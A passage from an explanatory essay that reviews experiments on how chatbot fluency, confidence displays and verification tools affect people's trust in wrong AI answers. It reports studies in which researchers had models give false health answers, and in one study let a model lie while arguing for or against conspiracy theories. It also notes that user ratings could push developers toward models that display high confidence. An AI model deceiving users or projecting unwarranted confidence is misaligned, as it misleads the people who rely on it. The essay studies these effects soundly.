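Adults can do this only if they find out about the mistakes. The students in the courtroom experiment could compare the witness's account with the victim's. Someone who asks a chatbot about a subject he doesn't know may never learn which answers were wrong, so confidence remains his main clue, as it was for Price et al.'s students.

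### Experiments with chatbots

Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style makes people more willing to believe false information. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The 477 participants thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a list, and the chatbot gave a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some participants got a more conversational version of the chatbot, and they found the information more credible than those who got a less conversational one.

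A chatty manner is different from certainty, and other experiments have found no effect from similar changes. Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, tested 606 people and found that neither human-like language nor displays of uncertainty changed how much they trusted a chatbot. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, found that when US adults used ChatGPT to check claims about the climate, their trust in its answers depended mainly on their own views, age and familiarity with the program. Answers with a more positive tone and richer content also seemed more credible, but this is a correlation, and the richer answers may have been better.

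Well-made arguments can mislead people too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It shifted average belief substantially in both directions, and was not consistently more persuasive when it argued against the theory. Participants found the model more informative when it argued for the theory.

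This comes close to showing directly that a model can make a persuasive case without relying on the facts. But truth had some advantages. Large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, and later corrections undid the effect of arguments in favor. People also wrote much more accurate practice posts for social media after hearing the case against a theory, while the case in favor had little effect on their posts.

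#### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose the questions to make the model fail, and its advice was wrong almost every time.

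The table shows the results for people who had no money at stake. The researchers did not report accuracy for the first two experiments.

| Experiment | Abstained without AI | Abstained with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

People with access to the AI almost stopped abstaining, and they got about a third as many answers right as people did without it. Some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out, because replacing abstentions with wrong guesses would not have changed the number of right answers. It made little difference whether people had to ask for the advice, as in the first four experiments, or saw it automatically, as in the last.

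In experiment 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Those without AI had an average confidence of 30 and got 28 percent right, so on average they were almost perfectly calibrated. Those with AI averaged 76 and got 10 percent right, an overconfidence of about 66 points. These gaps are approximate because the rating was not explicitly a probability, but 66 points is far more than anything in the usual tests of general knowledge. Among people who had money at stake, access to AI roughly doubled average confidence, from 38 to 74.

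Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this was not sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. If the chatbots they normally use are right about most things, the participants had some reason to expect good advice and may have been more like the nurse with the bad thermometer than like Clifford's shipowner. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered these questions correctly, apart from one about a vehicle in an Italian comedy. The experiments therefore show that the participants were severely overconfident, but are weaker evidence that they were irrational.

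The results also don't show how much of the effect came from fluency. Nobody received the same wrong answers in clumsy or hesitant wording, so people may have responded to having an answer at all. The researchers suggest that fluent answers may reduce how much people feel they need to know before replying. They also leave open the possibilities that people trusted the AI, or that committing to an answer seemed to have fewer downsides when one was already available.

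An AI's stated certainty can affect people's confidence separately from its answers. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with help from an AI system that gave its certainty as high or low. When the system's certainty was high, they were about a quarter of a point more confident in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. Whether its advice was right changed their confidence by only about 0.14 points.

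### Incentives and verification

Money made people more careful with wrong advice. In three of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. Among those with access to AI, the changes were:

| Experiment | Abstained, no money | Abstained, money | Right, no money | Right, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
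| 2 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| 4 | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

The advice was the same with and without money at stake, so people who stood to lose money must have relied on it less. In experiment 3, they asked for it on 4.5 of the 6 questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. Their improvement suggests that some participants already had reasons to doubt the advice but hadn't bothered to use them, which is a reason not to excuse the participants completely.

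The improvement was still small compared with the harm. Under the payment rule in experiment 3, the average participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. A participant who abstained every time would lose nothing.

Checking answers can also help. Liao and Sundar gave one group of users a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, another a button they could press to check it, and a third a button they had to press before continuing. A fourth group had none of these. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so. People who choose to check may already be more suspicious than others, so the effect of the optional button is hard to judge. Every answer in the experiment was also false, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have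 looked like an improvement too.

In a survey by Warren and colleagues, about 95 percent of 1,000 American chatbot users said they checked answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. Those who checked mostly searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was.

It may also help to answer before looking at the advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles this way. Most people who began with the right answer kept it even when the AI confidently recommended a wrong one. In the study by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants could see the advice before committing to an answer, and many of them lost right answers. The tasks differed too much for a firm comparison, but it would be easy to run an experiment that varied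 only whether people answered before or after seeing the advice.

### Confidence displays

If readers can't judge a model's confidence from its style, a developer could display that confidence next to each answer. Fregosi and colleagues' experiment shows that the accuracy of such displays matters a great deal. Their simulated AI was right on half the puzzles and labeled its confidence high, medium or low. The label was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one on eight puzzles, the reverse on seven, and medium on five.

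Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fit and by 2 points when it did not. The researchers call the fitting labels "calibrated", although a label that is high for right answers and low for wrong ones also discriminates perfectly. Some of this difference in accuracy is built into the design, since anyone who follows confident advice and ignores the rest will gain on puzzles where the label fits and lose on the others. The experiment does show that people use the labels.

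People rated advice with accurate confidence labels only slightly more useful than other advice, at an average of 2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale. Confidence made a larger difference, with confident advice averaging 2.48 and unconfident advice 1.87. A developer who relied on such ratings would learn to make systems display high confidence.

Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in June 2025, with 5,151 American adults. Each saw a screenshot of one conversation with a chatbot about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol. The chatbot's answer was correct in some screenshots and wrong in others. Some people also saw a confidence label, a percentage, a list of sources or a phrase such as "Plant experts agree", while a control group saw only the answer. Everyone rated the chatbot, learned whether it had been right, and then rated it again.

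Before they learned the truth, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Among those who saw some sign of the chatbot's confidence, the results were:

| | Average perceived accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |

Displaying high confidence with an answer raised its perceived accuracy as much as being right did, though both effects were small. The researchers showed high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so participants in this experiment could not have done better by paying attention to the display.

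Differences between the types of confidence display disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. This is sensible, because a confidence display is useful only while the reader doesn't know whether the answer is right. Disappointingly, the displays also had little effect before people found out. People saw only one screenshot and had nothing to decide, so they may have had little reason to look at it closely.

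The results also resembled those of the experiment with courtroom witnesses. Learning the truth lowered trust by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 points among those who had seen low confidence. But the people who saw high confidence had started with a better opinion of the chatbot, so their trust had more room to drop. With the witnesses, confidence left the speaker worse off than caution would have.

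Confidence displays also need an agreed meaning. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users and found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. Even a perfectly calibrated "85 percent" would make her less careful than she should be, since about one in seven of those answers would be wrong.

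A chatbot could instead decline to answer when it is unsure, as Nora did on her exam. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI adviser sometimes did this. Users who felt they had little expertise became less willing to accept its advice, even though the instructions had presented abstention favorably. Those who considered themselves experts became more willing, but only after they had seen it abstain. If this holds more widely, the people who most need an honest adviser may become less willing to listen to one that admits ignorance.

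### Fluency is no sign of stupidity either

Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a fact in fluent prose may make the opposite mistake and decide that there is no intelligence behind the prose. In the table with Paula, the chatbot's fluent answers were right half the time, the same as its answers overall, so its style gave a listener no reason to raise or lower his confidence from 50 percent.

Language models have proved hard theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, and they can explain those proofs in the same confident style they use when they give a wrong date. Mathematicians accept the results for reasons unrelated to that style. A checking program can test every step of a proof, regardless of how well the explanation reads.

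Distrust can also keep people from correcting their mistakes. In Fregosi and colleagues' puzzles, people who started with a wrong answer usually kept it when the AI gave the right one with low confidence, but usually switched when the AI gave it with high confidence.

Making chatbots sound humbler would not fix this. A developer could train a model to end every answer with "I may be wrong about this". The model would sound like Ruth, who knew which of her quiz answers were guesses, but it would be as uninformative as Martin, because every answer would have the same caveat. Users would lose confidence in its right and wrong answers alike. Some recent models can state their confidence as a percentage, which is more informative because it is usually higher for right answers, but a reader has to ask for it and know the model's record on similar questions.

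To judge a particular claim, readers need something that differs between true and false answers. In Warren and colleagues' physics problem, a force of 4 newtons pushes a 2 kg block across a frictionless surface. The chatbot's wrong answer multiplied the force by the mass to get an acceleration of 8 m/s², and it was laid out as neatly as the right answer of 2 m/s². Readers can still tell that the formula is wrong, because it implies that the same push speeds up a heavy block faster than a light one, which contradicts everyday experience of moving furniture.
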